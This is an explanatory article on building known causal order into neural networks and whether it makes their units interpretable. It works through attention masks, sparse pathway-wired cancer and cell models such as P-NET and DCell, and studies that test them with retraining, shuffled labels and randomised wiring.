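# Building causal order into neural networks, and whether it makes them easier to interpret

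## What it means to build a causal order into a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs come close to known answers. In an ordinary network, almost any quantity can influence almost any later one, and training determines which influences matter. Some designers restrict these influences because they already know an order in which their subject works. For example, cells copy DNA into RNA and build proteins from the RNA, and rain wets the soil before it reaches the river. The designers give the network only the connections that follow this order, or penalize the use of other connections during training.

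People who build a causal order into a network want better predictions, especially where data are scarce. They also want to be able to interpret the network's internal units, so that a unit labelled "soil water" rises and falls with the water in the soil. Accuracy is easy to measure, but interpretability is much harder, partly because the word covers several properties and a network can have one without the others.

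### Layers, causal graphs and interventions

A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and passes each sum through a nonlinear function: h = g(Wx + b). Each number in the new list h is the activation of one unit, and the next layer takes h as its input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about the insides of networks, uses an example with three such steps: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). The computational graph has an arrow from each quantity to whatever the network computes directly from it. In this example, the graph is X → H₁ → H₂ → Y.

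A causal graph describes the world, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each variable as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ is the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and Uᵢ is everything unexplained. Such a model contains more information than correlations do. Stork numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, yet changing the stork population would not change the birth rate. Intervening on a variable and observing what follows can distinguish causation from correlation. A hard intervention sets Xᵢ to a chosen value by replacing fᵢ with a constant, which cuts Xᵢ off from its causes. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise Uᵢ.

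Researchers perform the same operations inside networks. In the example from *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, setting a unit of H₂ to zero is a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of units with a simple linear formula is a soft one. In patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes it as standard to treat a network's computational graph as its causal graph. This is correct for the network's own computation, but the arrows can run opposite to causation in the world. In a network that estimates yesterday's rainfall from today's river level, they run from river to rain, even though the rain raised the river.

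Building a causal order into a network means making its calculations follow the direction of cause and effect in the subject it models. The known order becomes a structural prior, which is one kind of inductive bias. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) defines an inductive bias as the assumptions a learning algorithm uses to propose hypotheses about a whole problem, not only about the observed examples. Every network has many inductive biases. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) includes the activation function, data augmentation and the optimisation algorithm among them. A causal order is added to these other biases, which matters when judging whether the order is responsible for a result.

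### How attention works

Several of the designs use a Transformer, a network that handles its input as a list of tokens. A token is a vector of numbers that stands for a word, a gene or a measured variable. Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token the network computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned weights: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the product of i's query with the key of every token j and divides by a constant:

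score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The update to token i is the average of all the values under these weights.

In attention, information flows from the token that supplies the key and value to the token that supplies the query. If DNA is to influence RNA, the RNA token must supply the query. Suppose an RNA token scores 2 against a DNA token and 0 against a protein token. The attention weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so some protein information flows backwards into RNA. If the designer replaces the score of 0 with minus infinity, the weights become 1 and 0, which blocks that flow. If the designer lowers the 0 to −1 instead, the weights become 0.95 and 0.05, which reduces the flow without blocking it.

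Causal attention stops each token from drawing on later ones. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) calls it the standard paradigm for autoregressive language models, which produce text one token at a time. The name can mislead, because "causal" here refers to the order of the text and does not imply that each word causes the next.

### Ways to build the order in

The most direct method deletes weights. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, multiply each weight matrix, entry by entry, with a mask of zeros and ones. With one hidden layer the network becomes

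h = g((W ⊙ M₁)x + b),  y = f((V ⊙ M₂)h + c)

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The product M₂M₁ counts the paths from each input to each output. The masks respect a causal graph if this product has zeros exactly where the graph has no arrow. Many pairs of masks pass that test, and finding the pair that keeps the most connections is computationally intractable in general, so Chen and colleagues use a fast approximate procedure. The constraint is hard: where no path exists, a change in the input cannot alter the output, whatever weights training finds.

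Such a mask leaves the hidden units unlabeled. A second approach labels each hidden unit and restricts its inputs, so that a unit for a biological process receives only the genes that take part in it. *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* (2023) describes how to turn a causal graph into layers of this sort. The procedure makes a layer from the variables that have no causes in the graph, removes them from the graph, and repeats with the variables that have no causes left.

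In a Transformer with several types of data, or modalities, the designer can decide which modality queries which. For example, the designer can let RNA tokens query DNA tokens but not the reverse. This is a coarse prior because it fixes the order of whole data types but not which genes affect which.

Stacking layers can undo an attention mask. Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025), in *Transforming Causality*, give an example with three variables in which U₁ must not cause U₃. The mask blocks the direct route, but U₁ influences U₂'s token in the first layer, and that token influences U₃ in the second. This indirect influence is correct if U₁ really does affect U₃ through U₂. Even then, U₂'s token carries information about U₁ that may have nothing to do with U₂. Huang and colleagues prevent this leakage between layers by giving each variable separate tokens as a source and as a target, and allowing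 no exchange among the sources. Their printed formula multiplies the attention scores by a mask of zeros and ones before the softmax. Taken literally, this would exclude nothing, because a score of zero still gets a positive weight; excluded scores have to be set to minus infinity.

A soft constraint discourages a connection without removing it. One way to do this is to train the network to minimise the prediction error plus λ times the attention that flows against the known causal order. If λ is small, patterns in the data can override that order. Another way is to shift the attention scores directly. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model that estimates the effects of interventions from a table of data and partial causal knowledge. For each pair of variables, the user enters 1 for "is a cause", −1 for "is not a cause" or 0 for "unknown". The model raises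 the scores of known causes and lowers those of known non-causes by amounts it learned in training. The paper also tests a hard mask, which sets the score of every known non-cause to minus infinity. Soft shifts did better than hard masks on synthetic data, though all the gains over a model without a graph were small in absolute terms.

*Mask2Cause* (2026) uses a related method to learn the causal graph from data. It learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each pair of variables and adds the gate's logarithm to the attention score. All its other operations act on one token at a time, so information can pass between variables only through attention. If those operations mixed tokens, information could bypass the gates.

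Fixed equations are the strongest prior because they determine which quantities enter a calculation, as a mask does, and also how they enter and in what units. For example, a designer can set tomorrow's soil water equal to today's, plus rain, minus evaporation and drainage, and let the network learn only the rule for drainage. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that one can read a system's causal structure directly off its differential equations, provided that these describe the real mechanisms.

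### What "interpretable" can mean

A network has node meaning, the property most people have in mind, when a unit named after a real thing does represent that thing. The natural test is to compare the unit with measurements of the thing. Researchers also train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the thing from the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability claims should be stated in the language of causal inference. They warn that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that the network may not use it in its own calculation.

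A read-out is the set of attention weights, gradients or importance scores that a person uses to inspect a trained network, and it is faithful if it describes what drives the output. Attention weights can be unfaithful even though they look like a graph. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) argues that repeated mixing of tokens often separates raw attention weights from the true dependence of output on input, so it does not use them as causal explanations. A hard mask gives a partial guarantee of faithfulness. If it leaves no path from an input to an output, that input does not affect that output in any example, but the guarantee does not cover the paths that remain.

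A third property is stability over retraining. If retraining a network from different random starting weights changes a unit's role, a reader who interprets that unit learns about one training run and little about the subject. Joshi and colleagues show why this happens in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Adding any reversible transformation after the compression step and its inverse before the reconstruction step leaves the error unchanged. A label such as "unit 1 is speech and unit 2 is music" may therefore not hold after retraining, because a solution that blends the two has the same error.

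Finally, the network should respond to interventions as the real system would. If someone raises the soil-water unit, predicted river flow should change as real flow would change with wetter soil. A network can fail this test even when its internal structure looks well organised. In *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, Xun (2026) built a language model with a library of discrete slots, each assigned to a type of causal evidence, and placed the library so that it could sit on the path to the answer. After training with labels for the evidence types, the slots organised by type. Xun then edited the causal codes in the slots. All 150 edits registered in the library, but the answers moved by at most 0.0002. Inspecting the slots alone would not have revealed that their causal structure had almost no effect on the answers.

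Papers often conflate these properties. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports.

### The case for

This line of work starts from a general argument by Schölkopf and colleagues. Without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of hidden variables can produce the same observed data. A known causal graph rules some of them out, and a designer can fix the network's structure to match the graph. Training then searches fewer candidates, so in principle it needs fewer examples.

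Their more distinctive assumption is that the mechanisms in a causal system are independent, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, but altitude sets average temperature by nearly the same rule in both countries. A model that follows the causal direction learns the spread of altitudes and the rule for predicting temperature from altitude. When applied to the other country, it can keep the rule and relearn only the spread. A model that learns the spread of temperatures and predicts altitude from temperature has to change both parts. If a network has one module per mechanism, an engineer can retrain or replace a single module. Because the modules follow the causal graph, their inputs and outputs are named variables.

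Schölkopf and colleagues consider the objection that one could simply train a huge model on everything. They grant that larger models trained on larger datasets can often perform better in the short term. But they reply that nobody can check in advance whether the data were diverse enough, and that a learner that ignores valid assumptions should do worse than one that uses them. The second reply depends heavily on the assumptions being valid.

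There is fair evidence that building in causal structure improves data efficiency. Chen and colleagues compared their masked network, which uses the full causal graph, with one constrained only by the order of the variables. The full graph's advantage was clearest in small samples, and the error bars sometimes overlapped on larger samples of synthetic Gaussian data. Reuter and colleagues tested their model on semi-synthetic benchmarks, which simulate outcomes on top of realistic data. Partial causal knowledge cut the relative error in the average effect from 0.67 to 0.49 on one benchmark and from 0.46 to 0.17 on another, but the error rose from 0.98 to 1.09 on a third, which had very unbalanced groups. These results all concern prediction, and none shows that a person can interpret the network's units.

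### The case against

The causal graph may be wrong, and some errors do more harm than others. When Reuter and colleagues gave their model reversed arrows, performance fell quickly as the share of errors grew. Marking the same pairs as "unknown" did far less harm. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which uses a causal graph in the read-out to assign importance to inputs, tested graphs with a quarter, half or three quarters of the arrows corrupted. Removing or reversing arrows degraded the results substantially, but adding false ones barely mattered. The same may be true of wiring, because training can shrink the weight on an unneeded connection but cannot restore a missing one. The effect of a missing arrow also depends on which one it is. In *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026), leaving out one causal effect barely changed accuracy, but leaving out a different path did serious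 damage.

A network can often predict accurately even when its causal graph is wrong. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) arranges human-named concepts in a causal graph and predicts the final label through them. Its accuracy stayed stable when the researchers flipped, added or removed many of the arrows. They present this as robustness, and it is, but it also means that good accuracy is no evidence that the graph is correct. In *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025), a model of genetic interventions performed slightly worse when random connections replaced half of the biological ones. Its score for single interventions (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.945 to 0.927, with a spread of about 0.01 on each figure.

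Real systems also contain feedback. Genes produce proteins that switch genes on and off, and rain wets the soil, which feeds the evaporation that later falls as rain. A graph without loops cannot show this directly. The usual remedy is to unroll the system in time, so that the protein now affects the gene a moment later. The differential equations in Schölkopf and colleagues have this form. This works for measurements over time, but if the data contain only a single snapshot of each cell, the designer has to pick one direction of influence and drop the other.

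Even a correct graph can make a model less flexible. Reuter and colleagues found that their soft methods did slightly better on some measures when they gave the model all the causes of a variable, including indirect ones, rather than only the direct causes. They suspect that giving only the direct causes restricts attention too tightly.

A network may also learn the structure from training, without having it built in. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a plain Transformer to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Most networks for this task have a built-in rule about which atoms count as neighbours, but this one received only atom types, coordinates and a few global properties such as charge. Its attention still weakened with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later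 ones, and dropped off between 6 and 12 ångströms, where designers usually set a cutoff by hand. At one billion parameters, its accuracy was competitive with that of a physics-based network given the same training data and amount of computation. Because attention can be misleading, Kreiman and colleagues also tested the method on artificial datasets with known distance laws, and the exponents they recovered from attention were close to the true ones, though slightly low. Their main dataset was very large, so the result does not conflict with the case for building structure in, which is strongest when data are scarce.

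### A chain in which the wiring is right and the unit is wrong

In one causal chain, X → M → Y, the value of Y is always 2M, so when M = 5, Y = 10. A designer can build this chain into a network by giving it a unit for M that receives input only from X, and an output that receives input only from that unit. Training compares the output with the true value of Y but never uses the true value of M.

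One network that fits perfectly stores M and doubles it. Another stores

M′ = −3M + 2 = −13

and decodes

Y = −2(M′ − 2)/3 = −2 × (−15)/3 = 10.

The second network is correct for every value of M, since −2(−3M + 2 − 2)/3 = 2M. Both networks follow the wiring exactly, and no amount of data on X and Y can tell them apart. The same is true of a network that stores g(M), for any reversible function g, and undoes g before doubling. The wiring limits what M's unit can depend on but doesn't determine what the unit encodes.

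Anyone who read the second network's unit as the value of M would be misled, because the unit falls whenever M rises. Interventions based on that reading would also give the wrong result. Setting the unit to 7 to see the effect of M = 7 gives −2(7 − 2)/3, or about −3.3, but the true result is 14. The correct setting is −19.

If a single unit stores M in a converted form, a few measurements of M are enough to work out the conversion. Units that mix several quantities are harder to interpret. For example, if two intermediate quantities have the values 5 and 3, one unit can store their sum, 8, and another their difference, 2. The next layer can recover both values, even though neither unit corresponds to a quantity in the subject being modeled. The wiring prevents this mixing if the two quantities have different causes and each unit receives only the causes of its own quantity, but not if the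 quantities share all their causes.

To make the unit store the correct value of M, the designer can also add measured values of M to the training objective or write Y = 2M into the network as a fixed equation. With the equation fixed, a stored −13 yields −26, and training to reduce the error forces the unit back to 5.

A layer with more units than its variable needs may also fail to compute that variable. Suppose X is two numbers, 2 and 3, M is their sum, and Y is twice M. If a designer gives M two units to add capacity, that layer can store 2 and 3 unchanged and leave the adding and doubling to the output. Everything still passes through the layer labeled M, as the diagram X → M → Y requires, but that layer holds X instead of the sum.

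The copy can also hide a mistake in the graph. Suppose the first number affects Y by a second route, so that the true Y is 2M + 2 = 12. If a unit held only M, the network could not account for the extra 2, and its errors would point to a missing arrow. The copying layer predicts 12 without error, as would a single free unit that stored the finished answer in place of M. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a named unit carries information its name does not cover. Masking even encourages layers wide enough to hold a copy. *Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs* (2026) gives a recipe for a network that matches a given graph exactly, and it requires every hidden layer to have at least as many units as there are variables.

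### The attribution problem

A network with a built-in causal order may be easier to interpret than an ordinary one for reasons other than the order. It usually has far fewer connections, and sparsity alone makes any network easier to trace. Its inputs may come from another network that large-scale pretraining has already organised. Its training objective may include labels for the intermediate quantities, or its data may show the order so plainly that any model would learn it. Xun measured how much such a difference can contribute. In the larger of two models, slots with a built-in block structure but no labels showed some organisation by evidence type, 0.057 nats above chance (a nat is a unit of information). Slots with no built-in structure showed 0.047, and training with labels raised the figure to between 0.10 and 0.13. Most of what looked like causal structure therefore came from the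 training objective. To credit the causal order itself, a researcher needs a comparison in which only the order changes, for example against a network with the same number of connections placed at random.

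## Cancer and cell models wired by biological pathways

A pathway is a set of genes, proteins and other molecules that carry out one task in a cell, such as repairing DNA or responding to a hormone. Public databases, including Reactome, KEGG and the Gene Ontology, record which genes belong to which pathway and which narrow pathways belong to broader ones. Since 2018, many researchers have wired neural networks according to these records, so that each hidden unit is named after a gene, protein or pathway. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers on the approach, 46 of them about cancer. Several groups have tested whether these names justify treating a trained network as a map of a disease.

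### From database to mask

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (2018) introduced DCell, which predicts the growth of yeast cells from their genes. Each subsystem of the cell has its own group of units, and connections between groups follow the parent–child relations in the Gene Ontology. A single unit at the top of the hierarchy gives the predicted growth. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* gives the general rule for such designs: training can adjust the weight from term i to term j if i is a child of j, and otherwise the weight stays at 0.

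In *Developing the D-Cell*, Ideker describes a network of 2,526 subsystems that was trained on several million genotypes and simulated growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. About a fifth of the subsystems accounted for 80% of the importance for the prediction. The DCell paper, as quoted in *Modeling Structure in a Cell*, represents each subsystem with a group of 20 to 1,075 units because a single unit could not capture the states of a component with several functions. Groups this large could also copy their inputs instead of computing the subsystem's state.

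Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, built a network from individual proteins instead of a hierarchy of pathways. When a receptor on a cell's surface receives a signal, signalling proteins relay it to transcription factors, which switch genes on or off and so change gene expression, the amount of RNA made from each gene. They gave each signalling protein and transcription factor one hidden unit and took the connections from databases of known regulatory relationships. Because they could measure gene expression and wanted to predict whether the receptor had received a signal, they reversed the direction of every connection, making gene expression the input and the receptor the output.

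The researchers tested the design on T cells, a type of immune cell, some of which had stimulated receptors. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases. The design's median AUC was 0.984, compared with 0.948 to 0.985 for ordinary networks with the same number of units. The best of those ordinary networks had 151 times as many connections.

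The best-known design is P-NET. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1,013 prostate tumours to distinguish primary cancers from metastatic ones that resist hormone treatment (*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, 2021). Each gene has one unit with three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies (amplification) or has lost copies (deletion). Five layers of pathway units follow, from narrow to broad, with masks taken from the Reactome pathway database. If genes 1 and 2 belong to one pathway and genes 2 and 3 to another, the mask keeps four of the six possible weights and sets the other two to zero. The masks leave about 71,000 weights in the whole network, compared with more than 270 million in a dense network with the same units.

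P-NET also makes a prediction after every hidden layer and averages these predictions to get its final answer. Elmarakeby and colleagues added them so that each layer would be useful by itself. The predictions also let the gene layer affect the final answer without going through the pathway units.

None of these networks follows cause and effect all the way from input to output. The arrows in the protein network describe causal influence, but the computation goes in the opposite direction. In DCell and P-NET, most arrows mean that a narrow pathway is part of a broader one, not that it causes it. The databases provide known connections more than a causal order. As in the chain X → M → Y, these connections also don't determine what value a pathway unit should have, since the training data contain no measurements of pathway activity.

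### How importance scores rank the units

After training, researchers give each hidden unit an importance score and treat the top-ranked names as findings. Fortelny and Bock calculated the scores from the learned weights. For their network, P-NET, Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the units of a layer, so that the shares add up to the whole difference. A unit's score is the absolute value of the sum of its shares over all test patients. If a unit adds 0.4 for one patient and subtracts 0.4 for another, the two shares therefore cancel out in its score, even though the unit affected both predictions.

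P-NET ranked several known drivers of prostate cancer highly, including the genes AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, along with less expected ones such as MDM4. Elmarakeby and colleagues then found in the laboratory that disabling MDM4 slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells. In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene constructs, cells that made too much MDM4 tended to resist the drug enzalutamide. This is good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer, but little evidence about the pathway units, because MDM4's measurements go straight into the network and strong amplification of the gene was already more common in the resistant tumours than in the primary ones.

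The wiring did influence how genes were ranked. Neighbouring genes on a chromosome often gain copies together, so it is hard to tell from the data which one matters. Elmarakeby and colleagues report that MDM4 outscored neighbours such as PKP1 partly because of its place in the pathways. For another gene, EIF3E, they suspect the wiring accounts for most of the score. A built-in prior ought to help distinguish such genes, but the ranking then partly repeats what was already in the database.

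The same effect favours hubs, the few genes and pathways with very many connections. Suppose six genes predict an outcome equally well, and one feeds into pathway A and the other five into pathway B. If each gene contributes equally, B gets five sixths of the importance and A gets one sixth, only because B was assigned more genes. P-NET corrects for this by dividing a unit's score by its number of direct connections, but only if that number is more than five standard deviations above the average, so most well-connected units keep their full score.

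Fortelny and Bock had already seen this problem and a second one in 2020. When two units in a simulated network carried the same information, training relied on one or the other more or less at random, and their weights had a correlation of −0.79 across repeated runs. Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, forced the network to use both and raised the correlation to 0.99. On the T cell data, 10% dropout raised the median agreement between runs from 0.737 to 0.912 and left accuracy almost unchanged. To deal with hubs, they trained the same network on artificial inputs that were all equally informative and compared the real scores with those from that run.

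### Retraining, perfect inputs and shuffled labels

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, applied these checks to P-NET, which by their count has 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. They also looked at 25 published models of the same general kind and found only one that had been trained repeatedly and only one, DTox, whose interpretations had been compared with those of networks trained on shuffled labels.

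Retraining P-NET 50 times from different random starting weights barely changed its accuracy. Many importance scores also stayed close to the published ones, but a significant number did not. In each of the last two layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second across the retrained ones. Scores were far less stable in DTox, which uses the proteins a chemical compound is likely to bind to predict whether the compound is toxic. The correlation between the scores of two training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so the units that scored highest in one run could score lowest in another.

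For the next check, Esser-Skala and Fortelny replaced the patients' data with perfect inputs. They marked every gene as mutated and amplified in every metastatic case and as normal in every primary case. Each gene then predicted the label perfectly, so only the structure of the network could make one unit score higher than another. Some units still scored much higher than others, and they were the same units in run after run. When the network was trained on the patients' data, the top units scored well above what they had scored with perfect inputs, but many lower-ranked units scored no higher.

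They also shuffled the labels on the real patient data, so that there was nothing true to learn. Accuracy on new patients fell to chance, but the importance scores were again reproducible and about as large as those from the real labels. The correlation between these scores and the original ones was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the scores from perfect inputs. A correlation of 0.48 corresponds to 23% of the variance, so a sizeable part of P-NET's ranking can be predicted from a network that learned nothing about cancer.

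A unit's score correlated strongly with how many other units could send it information, directly or through intermediate units, and less strongly with its number of direct neighbours, so a correction based on direct connections is not enough. Esser-Skala and Fortelny instead put the scores from real and shuffled labels on a common scale, then subtracted each unit's average score under shuffled labels from its average under real ones. AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, kept a strongly positive score, which fits the central role of androgen signalling in prostate cancer. MDM4 also stayed positive. TP53 turned negative, and they conclude that network bias had driven its high rank.

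That conclusion about TP53 may go too far. Shuffling the labels does not change the mutation data, so the background score can reflect how often a gene is mutated as well as how it is wired into the network. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) found support for this concern in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*. They tested P-NET on simulated data in which a chosen gene had no connection with the outcome, and the gene still ranked higher the more often it was mutated. A negative corrected score means only that TP53 scored no higher than this background, not that it is unimportant in metastatic prostate cancer, where other research has identified it as a driver.

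Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers. The importance scores for different cancers had correlations between 0.55 and 0.83 before correction, and between −0.02 and 0.47 after it. The uncorrected correlations are suspiciously high for a method meant to find what is distinctive about each disease. The correction could have lowered them by removing a shared bias or by removing real similarities in how cancers spread, and the correlations alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Even so, anyone who compared the raw scores would have overestimated how much the four cancers have in common.

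### Replacing the pathways with random ones

These checks keep the biological wiring and change the data or the starting weights. Testing whether the biology in the wiring matters requires changing the wiring itself. The original P-NET study compared P-NET with a dense network that had the same number of weights, and P-NET did significantly better with at most 500 training samples. But the two networks differed in sparsity and layout as well as biological content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the biology.

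Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran the comparison on a large scale. They represented the wiring as a table with a row for each gene, a column for each pathway and a 1 wherever the gene belongs to the pathway. They shuffled the 1s so that each pathway kept the same number of genes, but with the genes chosen at random. For models that turn pathways into graphs or images, they used random graphs or images of the same density. They ran each model and its randomised version once on each of 20 different splits of the data into training and test sets.

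Caranzano and colleagues reviewed 20 models and tested 15. At one point they describe all 20 as having public code, but they could not get working code for two or the necessary data for three. Random pathways did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 15. In three, the randomised version was significantly better, but the gains were very small. DeepKEGG's AUC rose from 0.892 to 0.897, and the other two models improved by around 0.01 or less on their own measures. Repeating the test with 30 different randomisations in five of the models gave similar results, so the findings for those models did not depend on one particular randomisation.

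Real pathways may still give P-NET a small advantage, even though randomizing the links caused no significant loss. The AUC was 0.899 with real pathways, 0.896 with random links between genes and pathways, 0.887 with random links among pathways, and 0.892 with both randomized. The spread between runs was between 0.02 and 0.03, so 20 runs could easily miss a real loss of 0.01. But even if real, a difference that small would be little benefit from a curated database of human biology.

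Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, found the opposite for P-NET. They trained 30 networks with the real connections and 30 with random ones, made by shuffling P-NET's masks at equal sparsity. The random networks did significantly worse on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well a model identifies positive cases.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. Pedersen and colleagues varied only the starting weights and always tested on the same 102 patients, which makes small differences easier to detect but makes the result specific to those patients. Caranzano and colleagues drew new patients for each run, so their result is more general, but small differences are harder to detect. When shuffling connections, they also kept the number of genes in each pathway, while Pedersen and colleagues report preserving only the number of weights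 and the overall sparsity. A less constrained shuffle can leave some units with few or no inputs, which would reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to biology.

Evidence from other models is also mixed. Fortelny and Bock found that their T cell network generally predicted better than versions with shuffled connections. Selby and colleagues report that DrugCell, a successor to DCell that predicts drug responses, performed about as well as an unlabelled network of equal depth and sparsity. Using real pathways seems to improve accuracy a little in some cases, but often it does not.

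The title of the study by Caranzano and colleagues makes a stronger claim, that sparsity itself helps. Equal accuracy at equal sparsity shows only that the choice of connections matters little. Showing that sparsity helps also requires varying the amount of it. Caranzano and colleagues did this in five models by removing between 60% and 99% of the connections at random. In two of the models, at least one of these levels did significantly better than the level set by the pathways. However, they chose the best levels using the test results, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. They recommend tuning the level of sparsity, which is sensible however much the pathways contribute.

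### Named genes and named pathways

Caranzano and colleagues also conclude, from four models, that pathway-informed models had no clear advantage in interpretability. For DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return, they counted how many of the 100 input features with the highest importance scores were already linked to tumours. The count was 21 for the model with real pathways and 20 for the randomised one. In PINNet, a model of Alzheimer's disease, genes with a known link to the disease contributed significantly in both versions. For the other two models, the correlations between the two versions' rankings of the input features were 0.4 and 0.56.

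These numbers support a narrower conclusion. The counts of 21 and 20 may refer to different features, and whether 20 is a lot depends on how common known tumour features are among the inputs. The rank correlations show partial agreement, but two training runs of the same network also disagree somewhat, so the correlations would best be judged against that disagreement.

More importantly, all four comparisons concern inputs. An input that records the activity of TP53 means the same thing in the real and randomised networks, because its meaning comes from the measurement. A hidden unit labelled "cell cycle" receives genes that take part in the cell cycle when the pathways are real, but after randomisation it receives an arbitrary set of genes, so the label no longer applies. The randomised network therefore has no correctly labelled pathway units to compare with the real ones. Caranzano and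 colleagues left PathCNN out of the comparison because its explanations consist of whole pathways, and its randomised features no longer correspond to real ones.

The study therefore shows that researchers who only want a list of relevant genes can probably do without the pathways. It did not test whether the nodes represent the biology they are named after. Caranzano and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation they did not check, that sparse inputs may lead hidden units to mix several unrelated signals. If so, the names would be misleading even with the real wiring.

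Fortelny and Bock's experiments come closer, because their hidden units stand for proteins and they did rank those units after shuffling the connections. Before the correction for hubs, known regulators of T cell signalling ranked about as high in the shuffled networks as in the real one. A network can therefore produce a plausible list of proteins even when its connections no longer justify naming its units after them. After the correction, the real network was among the best at picking out known regulators, and the shuffled networks that did as well were those that still resembled it most. This is modest evidence that the real wiring helps identify which units matter, but it doesn't show whether a unit's value rises and falls with the activity of its protein.

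### Positive results from 2025 and 2026

Miller and colleagues, who include some of P-NET's original designers, tested whether P-NET could find artificial signals planted in data. In simulations based on real tumour mutations, P-NET ranked the planted gene first whenever it predicted better than chance. With real patient data, they added inherited mutations to the tumour mutations. Accuracy did not improve, but BRCA2, an established risk gene, rose from 388th to 78th among 4,854 genes. BRCA2 came first when P-NET was given only certain sets of inherited mutations. However, P-NET predicted poorly on those data, and the simulations had shown that rankings are uninformative when accuracy is near chance. Miller and colleagues compared P-NET with a random forest, a standard method built from many decision trees, but not with a randomly wired version of P-NET, and their rankings cover genes, not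 pathways.

Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added false connections to the biological ones. Training reduced the weights on the false connections to almost nothing, provided it penalised large weights strongly enough. This supports the idea that an extra connection does less harm than a missing one. The study tested the effect of adding errors to an otherwise correct network, not of replacing all the connections at random.

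One recent positive result includes a comparison with randomised wiring. In *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues (2026) predicted four cognitive test scores from blood samples of 452 people. Their network goes from DNA variants to DNA methylation (chemical marks that can silence genes), then to gene expression and finally to pathways. It had the lowest average squared error of all the models tested on every score. The real wiring did clearly better than equally sparse shuffled wiring on two of the four scores, but the pattern changed with absolute error instead of squared error.

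The network has fully connected branches alongside the masked ones, and it adds age, education and a blood marker of Alzheimer's disease near the output. Much of its accuracy may therefore come from paths that bypass the named units. The experiment gives evidence of better prediction for some outcomes, but the test set had only 136 people, and the experiment did not test what the hidden units represent.

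The most direct evidence about what nodes represent comes from crop genomics. In *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) predicted the flowering time of maize from about 20,000 DNA markers. Their model passes the markers through about 1,000 small subnetworks, one per gene, each of which receives only the markers associated with its gene's expression. Trained on a fifth of 693 maize lines, the model ranked the remaining lines better than the standard linear method in most comparisons. Kontolati and colleagues then compared each subnetwork's output with the measured expression of its gene, which the model had not been trained to predict. The correlation was moderate to strong for many of the genes that most affected the prediction.

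They repeated the test on simulated data about shoot branching, where they knew the true value of every intermediate quantity. The network had separate units for sucrose and the hormones auxin, cytokinin and strigolactone, but training used only the final outcome. The units' values correlated with the true values at 0.88 for auxin, 0.87 for cytokinin and 0.93 for sucrose, but only 0.15 for strigolactone. Strigolactone had little effect on the outcome in this simulation, so representing it inaccurately added little to the training error. The maize results fit that explanation less well, because the network's values for zap1, the gene with the second-largest effect on the prediction, correlated weakly with its measured expression.

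Kontolati and colleagues compared their networks with linear models and, in the simulation, with a fully connected network, but not with randomly wired ones. That comparison would be especially useful for the maize data because the expression measurements, though not training targets, determined which markers each gene's subnetwork received. A subnetwork given only markers that predict a gene's expression will probably correlate somewhat with that expression even before training. An untrained network with the same mask would show how much of the correlation comes from the choice of inputs, and a trained network with random markers would show how much remains when the inputs are not chosen this way.

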